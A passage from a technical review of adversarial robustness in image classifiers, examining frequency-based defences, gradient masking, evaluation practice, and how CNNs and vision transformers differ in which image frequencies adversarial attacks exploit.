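The defence helps slightly more when the attacker has a Euclidean budget. The largest drop is then proportional to $\sqrt{A^2+B^2}$, so removing sensitivity to either band always reduces it somewhat. But for the classifier with the low-frequency weakness, after high-frequency sensitivity is removed, the attacker needs a perturbation only 12% longer to cause the same drop.

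### Where the attacks went

To look for this shift in their own networks, Lukasik and colleagues attacked ordinary and penalised CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at 1/255 and averaged the spectra of the perturbations. Perturbations against the ordinary networks covered almost the whole spectrum but were strongest at the highest frequencies, while those against the penalised networks shifted to lower frequencies. Lukasik and colleagues take this as a sign of a successful defence against high-frequency perturbations.

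The spectra alone cannot show that the attack became weaker. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full budget, so the perturbation has about the same total energy for every network, and any energy that leaves the high frequencies must move to lower ones. The shifted attack worked almost as well as the original against the two ResNets, where accuracy under FGSM rose from 50.5% to 53.1% for ResNet-20 and from 59.6% to 59.9% for ResNet-9. For EfficientNet-B0, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 57.8%.

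Under AutoAttack the same networks gained between 7 and 18 points, so the penalty does hinder a stronger attacker at this budget. It seems mainly to limit the extra damage an attacker can do by taking many steps instead of one. Spectra of the AutoAttack perturbations would be more informative than those of the FGSM perturbations, but Lukasik and colleagues do not give them.

Huang and colleagues tested the shift in a different way. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20-step PGD, then removed the high frequencies from the attacked images and classified the filtered images. Without filtering, the ordinary network had 94.6% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% on attacked ones. The table shows accuracy in percent when only a central square of low frequencies is kept from the 32×32 spectrum.

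| Frequencies kept | Ordinary, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28×28 | 92.9 | 2.2 | 80.5 | 52.1 |
| 24×24 | 90.8 | 23.2 | 80.2 | 52.2 |
| 20×20 | 80.7 | 39.3 | 79.3 | 52.5 |
| 16×16 | 50.7 | 32.2 | 77.4 | 52.5 |

For the adversarially trained network, filtering the attacked images made no difference, so nearly all the harm came from the low frequencies. For the ordinary network, filtering undid some of the damage, but at 20×20 the remaining perturbation still lowered accuracy by 41 points. The attacker did not know about the filter and had not tried to put the perturbation in frequencies the filter would keep. Huang and colleagues conclude that an attacker with full access to a model can adapt to whichever frequencies the model uses, and that this is why such attacks are so hard to stop.

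Adversarial training also leaves models vulnerable at low frequencies. In *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, Bu, Huang and Cui added random noise with different cutoff frequencies to test images. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors from high-frequency noise but hardly changed the effect of very low-frequency noise. Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, so this result is better evidence for the direction of the improvement than for its size.

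### One brightness step or eight

The main results for the cosine-coefficient penalty use a perturbation budget of 1/255. The standard CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, which would let an attacker raise the loss eight times as much if the loss were linear.

RobustBench, the public leaderboard for AutoAttack results, uses only the standard budgets. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists ten of the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 models, with robust accuracies from 43.2% to 70.7% at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) reports 27% to 64% for robust models at the same budget, so it evidently omits the strongest model in *Auto-ART*. For ImageNet at 4/255, it reports 26% to 64%.

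The penalised CIFAR-10 networks scored between 29% and 54% under AutoAttack, with perturbations an eighth of the size used for similar scores on the leaderboard. In RobustBench's ranking for a Euclidean budget of 0.5, an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% under attack, whereas an adversarially trained ResNet-18 has 67.68% under attack.

On ImageNet, every network that Lukasik and colleagues trained without adversarial examples had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, even when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255. They don't explain this, but image size is probably a large part of the reason. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the attacker may change all of them. The perturbation can therefore have a Euclidean length of 1.5, compared with 0.2 for CIFAR-10. Daniely and Mehalel's theorem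 on random networks also suggests that smaller changes per pixel are enough to fool a network when images are larger.

ImageNet also has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so an attacker has more wrong answers that a small perturbation can produce. And if the main weakness is in the low and middle frequencies, the model is like the classifier with $A=6$, where blocking the high band adds no robustness. Still, accuracy under attack need not fall to zero. The Swin transformer that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained with a penalty on gradient size kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

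### When a failed attack looks like a defence

Gradient masking, in which PGD fails although harmful perturbations exist within the budget, has causes besides tiny gradients. The gradient may change direction so abruptly that each PGD step undoes the last, or the defence may contain an operation with no useful gradient, such as the rounding in JPEG compression.

The adversarially trained ResNet-9 of Lukasik and colleagues shows how misleading PGD can be. Without the filter penalty, it had 52.8% accuracy under 40-step PGD and 0.00% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.8% and 40.1% with the penalty. PGD alone would have ranked the network without the penalty slightly higher. Gradient masking may explain only part of the gap between the two attacks, because the PGD figure comes from the epoch with the best PGD accuracy, while the AutoAttack figure may come from a later one, after training had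 collapsed.

Some results for wavelet networks need the same caution. Wavelets split an image into broad shapes and fine detail, much as a Fourier transform does, but separately for each small region. In *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022) tested three such networks on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training. Under PGD at about 8/255, a standard budget, a wavelet CNN had 24.4% accuracy and a related design, the scattering network, had 23.1%, whereas an ordinary wide ResNet had 0%. The wavelet networks' figures are remarkably high for networks without adversarial training, but they could be a result of masking, because Yan and colleagues used components of AutoAttack only on the adversarially trained networks.

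There is little sign that the cosine-coefficient penalty works by masking gradients. The operations added by the cosine decomposition are linear and give the same output as an ordinary convolution, so they do not block gradients. AutoAttack also includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. Masking would normally widen the gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, but with the penalty it shrank from 20 points to 15 for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

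### What a sound test needs

The attacker should have access to the complete defended model, including any step that filters the image. Fourier transforms and fixed filters are linear, so gradients pass through them. If a step blocks the gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which uses the real step in the forward pass and a smooth approximation when computing gradients. Yan and colleagues included BPDA in their tests, with perturbation budgets from zero to about 40/255.

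Attacks that do not use the model's gradients provide another check. *Auto-ART* screens models for masking before the main evaluation, and one criterion is a difference of more than 0.15 between attacks with and without access to the model's internals. Attacks with full access should be stronger, since the attacker can always ignore the extra information.

Band-limited attacks offer a similar check that is specific to frequency defences. An unrestricted attack can use every perturbation available to a low-frequency one, so if the low-frequency attack succeeds more often, the unrestricted attack has missed some that work, and the reported robust accuracy is too high. Band-limited attacks also show whether the defence makes the model harder to attack at low frequencies. If a low-frequency attack works equally well before and after the defence, the defence has only removed the attacker's high-frequency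 options.

Robust accuracy should also fall towards zero as the attacker's budget grows, and the budget must be defined the same way throughout. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in the Spatial Frequency Domain*, Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024) replaced the first layers of several CNNs with a fixed cosine transform of each 8×8 block of pixels. In one of these CNNs, a DenseNet, this raised accuracy on enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 19.6% to 58.4% under PGD at about 0.8/255. When the attacker changed the cosine coefficients directly, by up to 0.003 of their range, accuracy fell to 0%.

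The adaptive attack's limit on the coefficients allowed pixels to change by as much as 31 brightness steps, about forty times the original budget, and the perturbations were visible. The defence's apparent collapse may therefore be due to the larger budget. A fairer test would let the attacker choose the coefficients but then return the pixels to within 0.8/255 of their original values. The original gain is also hard to attribute to frequency, because the transform discards nothing and preserves Euclidean distances. It therefore cannot weaken a perturbation, and later layers can still use every high frequency.

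By these standards, the tests of the cosine-coefficient penalty are good but incomplete. Lukasik and colleagues ran AutoAttack, but they did not run band-limited attacks or measure accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets.

### When adversarial training removes too much detail

Several groups think adversarially trained networks have the opposite problem and use too little fine detail. In the filtering experiment above, the adversarially trained network lost only about three points of ordinary accuracy when three quarters of the frequencies were missing. Its accuracy with all frequencies, 80.6%, was almost the same as the ordinary network's accuracy with a 20×20 square. Huang and colleagues infer that adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy because the networks use too little fine detail.

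The match between these two numbers is weak evidence, because an ordinary network does badly on filtered images partly because it has never seen any. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on smoothed CIFAR-10 images, it lost only about 3% accuracy on the originals, whereas adversarial training lowered accuracy by 14 points here. Unless their smoothing was much milder, missing detail can explain only part of the 14-point loss.

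The remedy that Huang and colleagues propose does not restore fine detail either. For an image $x$ and its attacked version $x'$, they add to the adversarial training loss

$$\lambda\,\big\|F(f(x)) - F(f(x'))\big\|_1,$$

where $f$ gives the class scores and $F$ is the Fourier transform. The transform acts on the list of ten scores, not on the image. The order of the classes is arbitrary, so a "high frequency" in this list has no connection with fine detail. In effect, the term asks for similar scores before and after the attack. Lukasik and colleagues describe the method as amplifying high frequencies, but nothing in this loss does so.

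Huang and colleagues combine the high-frequency penalty with stochastic weight averaging, which averages the network's weights over several epochs. This smooths each weight over time, not the pattern of weights across the filter, although they describe it as smoothing the filters. Compared with averaging alone, adding the penalty raised PGD accuracy from 55.2% to 60.1% and AutoAttack accuracy by less than half as much. It also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 86.2% to 81.1%, although they had set out to explain low accuracy on such images.

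Bu and colleagues push the features further towards low frequencies. They insert a module after each stage of a CNN that computes a smoothed copy $\hat x$ of the feature maps $x$ and outputs

$$\alpha\hat x + (1-\alpha)(x-\hat x).$$

At $\alpha = ½$ the output is the original at half strength, and at $\alpha = 1$ only the smoothed copy remains. The network learns a value of $\alpha$ between ½ and 1 for each channel, so the module can never give fine detail more weight than the smoothed copy. In a wide ResNet, $\alpha$ averaged 0.69, 0.70 and 0.77 from the earliest stage to the last.

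Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024) try to restore high frequencies in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*. They add a module after the first convolution that uses a fixed high-pass filter to help produce an attention map, which gives each value in the feature maps a weight between 0 and 1. A small three-layer network processes the features weighted by this map, and the module adds the result to the remaining features. An extra loss term keeps the attention to high frequencies from falling too low. To check for gradient masking, they tried perturbations built on other networks, and accuracy under these attacks rose by one or two points in most cases.

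Yan and colleagues replace one downsampling step near the end of a wide ResNet with wavelet pooling. For each 2×2 block with values $a, b, c, d$, the Haar wavelet transform gives an average and three kinds of detail:

$$\frac{a+b+c+d}{2},\quad \frac{a+b-c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b+c-d}{2},\quad \frac{a-b-c+d}{2}.$$

The pooling step then averages these four numbers, with the aim of preserving detail. But $b$, $c$ and $d$ cancel, leaving $a/2$. The layer therefore keeps one value in four and discards the others, which is downsampling without smoothing first and causes aliasing. It does not balance frequencies, whatever its effect on robustness.

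The table compares the methods using a WideResNet-34-10, a wide 34-layer CNN, on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of about 8/255. Some networks also used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the images during training. Accuracy is in percent.

| Change to adversarial training | AutoAttack | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned class scores, with weight averaging | 52.3 → 54.4 | 86.2 → 81.1 |
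| More low frequencies | 51.4 → 51.9 | 85.3 → 86.0 |
| More low frequencies, with AWP | 53.9 → 55.2 | 85.6 → 85.2 |
| High frequencies restored | 51.7 → 53.8 | 85.2 → 85.9 |
| High frequencies restored, with AWP | 53.9 → 54.6 | 85.6 → 85.2 |
| Wavelet pooling (one AutoAttack component only) | 51.6 → 51.8 | 87.3 → 87.3 |

### Do the remedies contradict the filter penalty?

Adding low frequencies and restoring high ones both raised robust accuracy by one or two points at most. If the balance between frequencies limited these networks' robust accuracy, at least one of these changes should have lowered it. Bu and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with $\alpha$ fixed at different values. PGD accuracy was 53.2% at $\alpha=0.1$, which strongly favours fine detail, and 54.2% at $\alpha=1$, which removes it. Later layers can rescale their inputs, so the weighting may matter little as long as some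 of each band reaches them.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues give a similar impression. They trained one ResNet-18 on only the features with high-frequency attention and another on only those with low-frequency attention. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 46.3% and 46.1%, respectively, compared with 47.1% for the original network. However, these labels are loose because multiplying a feature map by an attention map does not isolate a frequency band, so the "high-frequency" features still contain broad patterns. The extra layers in the full module could also help for reasons unrelated to frequency.

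Lukasik and colleagues designed the filter penalty for networks with a different problem, so these results do not refute it. In terms of the two-band classifier, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a large $B$, and lowering it improves robustness until $B$ equals $A$. Adversarial training has already made $B$ small. Under a per-pixel budget, lowering it further does not improve robustness, while raising it as far as $A$ does not reduce robustness and might improve ordinary accuracy.

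This account predicts that the filter penalty should add little to adversarial training, as was the case for ResNet-20. It does not explain the result for EfficientNet-B0, where the penalty raised both robust and ordinary accuracy. That network had only 63% ordinary accuracy after adversarial training without the penalty, so it may have had other problems that the penalty reduced.

### The case for a modest aim

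Lukasik and colleagues can fairly reply that they promised only a network that copes better with many kinds of change, including very small adversarial ones, not protection against standard attacks. They argue that nobody can list every disturbance a self-driving car's camera will meet, and that training on a finite selection takes longer and risks overfitting to it. A preference for low frequencies does not require choosing the disturbances in advance.

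For common corruptions, this is a good argument. Adversarial training lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 68.1% to 57.4%, whereas the filter penalty raised it to 71.9%. Someone worried about blur and frost but not about attackers has reason to prefer the penalty.

The argument is weaker for adversarial perturbations, because an attacker can change pixels by more than one brightness step. Perturbations at the standard budgets may be easy to detect, but that helps only if the system includes a detector, which an attacker can also try to fool. Native robustness can also be higher than this, as the Swin transformer with the gradient-size penalty shows.

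## How vision transformers respond to different frequencies

The filter penalties described so far all target convolutional networks. Whether the idea could work for vision transformers depends first on which frequencies transformers are sensitive to. They seem to rely on fine detail less than CNNs do, but ordinarily trained transformers are still not robust at standard perturbation budgets. The common explanation is that self-attention smooths while convolution sharpens, so fine detail should rarely fool a transformer, but it is doubtful that smoothing accounts for the difference.

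### Why self-attention tends to smooth

In a self-attention layer, token $i$ receives the output

$$y_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad A_{ij} > 0, \qquad \sum_j A_{ij} = 1,$$

where $v_j$ is a vector computed from token $j$. The softmax function produces the weights $A_{ij}$. It exponentiates a score for each pair of tokens and divides by the total, so the weights are always positive and sum to one. Every output is therefore an average. A convolution can subtract a pixel's neighbours from it, as the comparing filter does, but an average cannot.

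In a simple example with four tokens of one number each, a layer replaces each number with a weighted average, giving weight 0.4 to the token itself and 0.2 to each of the others. The layer leaves the uniform pattern $(1,1,1,1)$ unchanged but shrinks the alternating pattern $(1,-1,1,-1)$ to a fifth of its size, since $0.4 - 0.2 + 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.2$. After three such layers, less than 1% of the alternating pattern is left.

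*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proved that something similar happens with any softmax weights. If a network applies an attention matrix repeatedly, the differences between tokens disappear and only a uniform value remains, because the uniform pattern has eigenvalue 1 and all the other eigenvalues are smaller in magnitude. The paper extends this result to a sequence of different attention matrices.

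Wang and colleagues count everything except the average over tokens as high-frequency, so the theorem is narrower than the phrase "low-pass filter" suggests. In the example, the broad pattern $(1,1,-1,-1)$ also shrinks to exactly a fifth, because the layer shrinks all variation equally, whether broad or fine.

They also give a limit on how much variation can survive one layer. If $H(X)$ is the part of the tokens that differs from their average, then

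$$\|H(Y)\|_F \le \sqrt{\frac{n e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|_2\,\|H(X)\|_F,$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens, $\alpha$ is the largest absolute score, and $W_V$ is the matrix that produces the vectors $v_j$. The square root is never below 1, and for 196 tokens it is already 2.7 at $\alpha = 1$. The formula therefore guarantees smoothing only when $W_V$ is small. To guarantee it for any scores, the norm of $W_V$ would have to be below $1/\sqrt n$, or 1/14 for 196 tokens.

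Attention only tends to smooth its input, and a single layer can also create fine detail. For example, if the input is the broad pattern $(1,1,0,0)$, and tokens 1 and 3 put nearly all their weight on token 1 while tokens 2 and 4 put theirs on token 3, the output is close to $(1,0,1,0)$. No convolution can do this, because a convolution cannot add frequencies that are missing from its input. The convolution theorem does not apply to attention because attention weights depend on content and position.

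In *Spectral-Adaptive Modulation Networks for Visual Perception*, Yun, Yoo and colleagues (2025) compared simulations of convolution and attention with random weights on a 16×16 grid of patches. Small filters let through middle and high frequencies as well as low ones, while large filters behaved much like attention. This suggests that the size of the neighbourhood matters more than attention itself. However, they define frequency on a graph that links each patch to the patches it can draw on. When every patch is linked to every other, as in attention, all non-uniform patterns have the same frequency, so the simulation has the same limitation as the theorem.

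### What residual connections and MLP layers change

Each attention layer, and each small per-token network (MLP) that follows one, also has a skip connection around it, called a residual connection in transformers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the MLPs and residual connections slow the smoothing, but argue that a deep transformer must still gradually lose its high frequencies because these parts amplify all frequencies by the same factor.

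Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that this smoothing is not inevitable. In the four-token example, suppose the layer multiplies the averaged values by a number $h$ before adding them to the input. Each layer then multiplies the uniform pattern by $1+h$ and all other patterns by $1+0.2h$. With $h=1$, the factors are 2 and 1.2, so after 12 layers the ratio of the variation to the uniform part has fallen to 0.2% of its original value. With $h=-0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, so this ratio nearly doubles at every layer. A negative $h$ subtracts a smoothed copy from the input, and a skip connection in a CNN can rebuild a detector of fine detail in the same way.

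Their general result has the same form, with the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights in place of $h$. It assumes that every layer has the same attention and weights, and it leaves out normalisation and the MLP. Dovonon and colleagues found that features became smoother with depth in four pretrained ImageNet transformers, but less smooth in a small transformer trained on CIFAR images.

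Park and Kim (2022), in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, measured how each layer changes the high frequencies in the feature maps. They took the Fourier transform of the maps before and after every layer and compared the strength of the highest frequency with that of frequency zero. Attention layers almost always reduced the high frequencies, except early in the network, where they increased them. MLP layers increased them. PiT and Swin, two transformers that work at several resolutions, showed the same general pattern. Park and Kim note that the proof by Wang and colleagues does not guarantee that a whole attention block smooths its input.

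An MLP can raise spatial frequencies even though it never mixes tokens, because its nonlinear function can turn a gentle slope across tokens into a sharp step. How much it raises them depends on training. In *Spec²R*, Wróbel, Tabor and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of ViT-B/16, which has 16-pixel patches: DINO, trained without labels, and DeiT-III, trained to classify. They tracked from block to block the average spatial frequency of the three strongest patterns in the final features. This average fell through the early blocks of DINO but rose in DeiT-III, mainly because of the MLPs in blocks 5 to 8. Attention added almost no high frequencies in either model.

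### Patches are not pixels

All these measurements concern variation from one token to the next, which is different from fine detail in the image. A ViT-B/16 divides a 224×224 image into a 14×14 grid of patches. The fastest variation this grid can represent alternates from patch to patch, giving 7 cycles across the image. The pixels can represent up to 112 cycles, so even the highest frequency between tokens is a low frequency in the image.

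Suppose an attacker adds one-pixel stripes, the finest possible pattern, to the whole image. Each patch is 16 pixels wide, so every patch receives the same stripes, and the patch embedding adds the same vector to every token. Averaging identical changes gives the same change, whatever the weights, so attention cannot smooth the stripes away, apart from small differences that arise because normalisation rescales each token separately. Attention could, however, weaken a perturbation with a much lower image frequency, such as a broad wave that makes patches alternate between light and dark.

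The fine detail of random noise, however, varies from patch to patch and partly cancels in the average. This may help explain another result from Park and Kim, who added random noise from narrow frequency bands to images and recorded the loss of accuracy. A ResNet was vulnerable to high-frequency noise and a ViT to low-frequency noise. An attacker can coordinate changes across patches, so tests with actual attacks are more informative.

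*Improving Vision Transformers by Revisiting High-frequency Components* (2022) found that a ViT-B classified images filtered to keep only low frequencies more accurately than a ResNet did, but captured high-frequency content less well. Swin and two other transformers with more local designs matched ViT-B on low frequencies and beat it on high ones. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise found that, on ImageNet, CNNs depend more on high-frequency texture than ViTs do.

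### Attacks split by frequency

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) ran 40-step PGD against ImageNet models and used a cosine transform to split each perturbation into low- and high-frequency parts. It then added either part alone, or the whole perturbation, to the image. The table gives accuracy in percent at a per-pixel budget of 0.003 (about 0.8/255). T2T-ViT merges neighbouring patches step by step before the main transformer, and MLP-Mixer mixes image patches with fixed learned weights instead of attention.

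| Model | Unaltered images | Low part of PGD | High part of PGD | Full PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6 | 68.1 | 60.7 | 24.6 | 6.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7 | 64.3 | 53.1 | 14.6 | 5.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2 | 64.1 | 62.3 | 23.4 | 8.5 |
| ViT-B/16 on ResNet features | 84.0 | 81.4 | 29.2 | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 80.1 | 77.2 | 20.5 | 7.0 | 0.1 |
| MLP-Mixer-B/16 | 73.8 | 64.7 | 32.5 | 10.7 | 3.8 |
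| ConvNeXt-S (CNN) | 82.7 | 79.0 | 24.4 | 8.1 | 0.0 |
| ResNet50-32x4d (CNN) | 77.6 | 66.3 | 17.1 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The high-frequency part of the perturbation lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 60 points and ViT-B's by only 23. The low-frequency part lowered each model's accuracy by about 11 points. Feeding ViT-B ResNet features instead of raw patches raised its accuracy on unperturbed images but made it much more vulnerable to high frequencies. Both versions of ViT-B were pretrained on the same large dataset, so this is good evidence that convolutional layers increase sensitivity to high frequencies.

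The two columns are hard to compare, though, because the low-pass filter keeps 32×32 of the 224×224 cosine coefficients, or 2%, while the high-pass filter keeps 192×192, or 73%. Neither keeps the remaining quarter. The high-frequency part would probably do more damage simply because it contains more coefficients. Yet for ViT-L at a budget of 0.01, the low-frequency part did almost as much damage, reducing accuracy to 50.2%, compared with 47.5% for the high-frequency part.

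Shao and colleagues also filtered the perturbations only after PGD had finished. The results show which frequencies made an ordinary attack effective, but an attacker restricted to low frequencies from the start would find more effective low-frequency perturbations. The low-frequency column therefore overstates every model's robustness to low-frequency attacks.

At the smallest budget, 0.001 or about a quarter of a brightness step, the plain ViTs did better than the CNNs under AutoAttack too. ViT-S had 48.1% accuracy, ViT-B 39.8%, and the best CNN 21.6%. But attention alone cannot account for this ranking, because MLP-Mixer, which has no attention, had 34.5%, while Swin-S, which has it, had 7.9%. Large patches, which the three plain ViTs and MLP-Mixer share, may matter more, although these models also differ from the CNNs in training.

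Shao and colleagues also test robustness without relying on any particular attack. They place a denoiser in front of the model, classify many noisy copies of each image and take a vote. This can guarantee, with high probability, that no perturbation within a certain Euclidean length changes the answer. At length 0.5, the guarantee held for 39.7% of images with ViT-S, 34.8% with ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% with a ResNet-50. The test does not isolate the model's robustness, because the guarantee covers the denoiser, model and vote together, and the denoiser was harder to train for the ResNets.

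### Where the damage lies in successful attacks

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked models with 20-step PGD at 8/255 and then passed the attacked images through low-pass filters of increasing width. Unlike Shao and colleagues, they filtered the whole image, not just the perturbation, so a narrow filter also removes detail that the model needs. For comparison, they therefore also tested each model on filtered copies of the original images.

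With four CNNs on CIFAR-10, the narrowest filters left almost no difference between attacked and original images. As the filter widened, accuracy on attacked images rose to a peak of about 40% and then fell to 0%. With ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B (a ViT trained with a more data-efficient recipe), the attack already lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies, and accuracy began to fall at low and middle frequencies, also ending at 0%. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with FGSM, AutoAttack and an attack with a Euclidean penalty.

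Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations harm transformers mainly through their low and middle frequencies, and CNNs through their middle and high ones. They also suggest filtering out the middle and high frequencies can make a CNN less vulnerable. This holds only if the attacker does not expect the filter, the same objection Yin and colleagues raised against JPEG compression.

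Caro and colleagues attacked pretrained ImageNet models and measured the frequency below which half of a perturbation's energy lies. This frequency was highest for pure CNNs and lower for vision transformers, with hybrids and MLP-based models in between. Among ViTs with patches of 8, 16 and 32 pixels, it was higher for smaller patches. This fits the argument that a small filter cannot be selective about frequency, but the effect may not come from the patch embedding, because patch size also changes the number of tokens. A 224×224-pixel image gives 784 tokens with 8-pixel patches and 49 with 32-pixel patches.

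The gradients that Krishnamachari and colleagues measured suggested the opposite pattern, but gradients describe a model's response to tiny changes, and attacks with larger budgets may produce different perturbations.

### Attacks on phase

In an ordinary pixel attack, the search for a perturbation may favour high frequencies, which would be unfair to CNNs. Kim, Kim and Lee (2024), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, therefore attacked the Fourier transform directly. Each Fourier coefficient has a magnitude $M$, the strength of the wave, and a phase $\phi$, which determines where its peaks fall. Their attack changes the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels, and it minimises

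$$\lambda\,\|X' - X\|_2 - L(X', y),$$

where $X'$ is the attacked image, $L$ is the classification loss, and $\lambda$ controls how much a visible change counts against the attack. They compared attacks by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the change is smaller.

A phase attack has a built-in preference for low frequencies in photographs. Shifting a phase by $\theta$ changes the coefficient by

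$$\big|M e^{i(\phi+\theta)} - M e^{i\phi}\big| = 2M\,\big|\sin(\theta/2)\big|,$$

which is never more than $2M$. Fine detail in photographs has small magnitudes, so the attack has little to work with there.

Kim and colleagues compared pixel, magnitude and phase attacks. The pixel attack was the strongest against two ResNets, and the phase attack was the strongest against ViT-B, ViT-L and Swin-B. Where attack success rates were high, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to the pixel attack but more vulnerable to the magnitude and phase attacks. The attacks changed mostly low frequencies in the image when targeting the transformers and mostly high frequencies when targeting ResNet-50. Limiting the phase attack to high frequencies made it more effective against ResNet-50 and much less effective against ViT-B.

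A pixel attack can produce any image that a phase attack can, so a perfect pixel attack would always do at least as well. Where the phase attack did better in these results, the search over pixels must have missed stronger perturbations. The same applies to ResNet-50, where the restricted attack beat the unrestricted one.

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation that fits this reading. They moved images in a straight line towards their attacked versions and tracked the features of ViT-B and Swin-B. The features changed direction sharply under pixel attacks but barely under phase attacks. Gradients are less useful for finding attacks when features change direction this sharply, so some of the robustness that transformers show under PGD may be a failure of the attack. AutoAttack is a partial check on this. It reduced ViT-B from 14.6% to 5.4% in the table above, but the plain ViTs remained more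 robust than the CNNs.

Phase also matters more to transformers than to convolutional networks when there is no attack. Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B assigned 33.9% of these mixtures to the class of the image that supplied the phases, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Almost no mixtures were assigned to the class of the image that supplied the magnitudes. Phases carry most of the information about where edges lie, so this result fits the idea that transformers rely more on shape.

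The transformers' disadvantage disappeared for the smallest changes. Above a PSNR of about 45 to 50 dB, the ViTs and DeiT-S were about as robust as the ResNets to phase and magnitude attacks, and all the transformers were more robust to pixel attacks. A PSNR of 45 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 1.4 brightness steps on the 0–255 scale, and 50 dB to 0.8. The ranking therefore changes near the 1/255 budget used in most tests of native robustness.

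### Architecture or training?

Most of these comparisons use public models that different groups trained in different ways. The ViTs tested by Shao and colleagues were pretrained on 14 million images before training on ImageNet, while most of the CNNs were trained only on ImageNet. Transformers are also usually trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) and a different optimiser.

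*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021), by Bai, Mei and colleagues, compared DeiT-S with a ResNet-50 of similar capacity, using the same optimiser, settings and augmentation for both, according to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025). When the CNN was trained with the transformer's recipe, the difference in adversarial robustness disappeared, including under AutoAttack. Transformers kept an advantage on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylised ones, which Bai and colleagues attribute to self-attention.

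Later surveys mostly agree with them. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) says that early claims often relied on comparing large, heavily pretrained transformers with smaller CNNs, and that CNNs can match or beat transformers against PGD under controlled conditions. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) cites a 2022 study with a similar result and a 2024 study in which a regularisation method made ViTs more robust than CNNs.

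The training recipe made a large difference to robustness in the tests by Shao and colleagues. They defend their use of public models by arguing, fairly, that a single recipe may suit one architecture better than another. Their models included a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights where small changes barely raise the loss. At a budget of 0.001, it had 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 39.8% for the standard ViT-B/16. This 20-point gap within one architecture is slightly larger than the 18-point gap between the standard ViT-B/16 and the best CNN.

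They also tested whether more training data explains the advantage, and found that two CNNs pretrained on 100 million and 940 million images were no more robust than CNNs trained on ImageNet alone. More data is therefore an unlikely explanation, which leaves the augmentation and the optimiser as the main candidates on the training side.

Training affects how a model responds to different frequencies, as well as its robustness. Kim and colleagues found that the standard DeiT-S, which learns partly by imitating a CNN, was most vulnerable to pixel attacks, as the ResNets were. A DeiT-S trained without the CNN teacher was most vulnerable to phase attacks, like the other transformers. DINO and DeiT-III are both ViT-B/16s, so the contrast between them also comes from training.

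Still, the difference in frequency preference does not seem to come from training alone. Park and Kim trained their ResNet-50 and small ViT with the same DeiT-style recipe, yet the two models were vulnerable to noise at different frequencies. Together with the experiment by Bai and colleagues, this suggests that architecture has a lasting effect on which frequencies a model is sensitive to, and much less effect on how robust it is. However, the evidence comes from different models and different tests. Running band-limited attacks on CNNs and transformers trained with the same recipe would be the experiment most likely to settle the question, but nobody appears to have done this, even in 2025 or 2026.

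### Less sensitive to fine detail, but not robust

In terms of the two-band classifier, a transformer seems to have a smaller high-frequency sensitivity $B$ than a CNN, but its low-frequency sensitivity $A$ may be as large or larger. Its advantage should therefore disappear as the budget grows, which matches the figures from Shao and colleagues. Under AutoAttack, the accuracy of the standard ViT-B/16 fell from 39.8% at a budget of 0.001 to 5.4% at 0.003 and 0.6% at 0.005. At 0.01, still below the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255, no model exceeded 0.1%. Chen and colleagues also found clear differences in frequency between CNNs and transformers at 8/255, where both had zero accuracy.

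Shao and colleagues report a strong link between using high frequencies less and being more robust. Their high-frequency band contains almost three quarters of the spectrum, so a model that withstands the part of a perturbation in that band would be expected to do well against the whole perturbation. The link is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that using high frequencies less makes a model robust.

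An intervention would be better evidence, and Wróbel and colleagues provide one. They fine-tuned three pretrained transformers with a penalty that applies whenever the average frequency of the token features rises from one block to the next:

$$\sum_{i}\max\big(\mu_i - \mu_{i-1},\,0\big),$$

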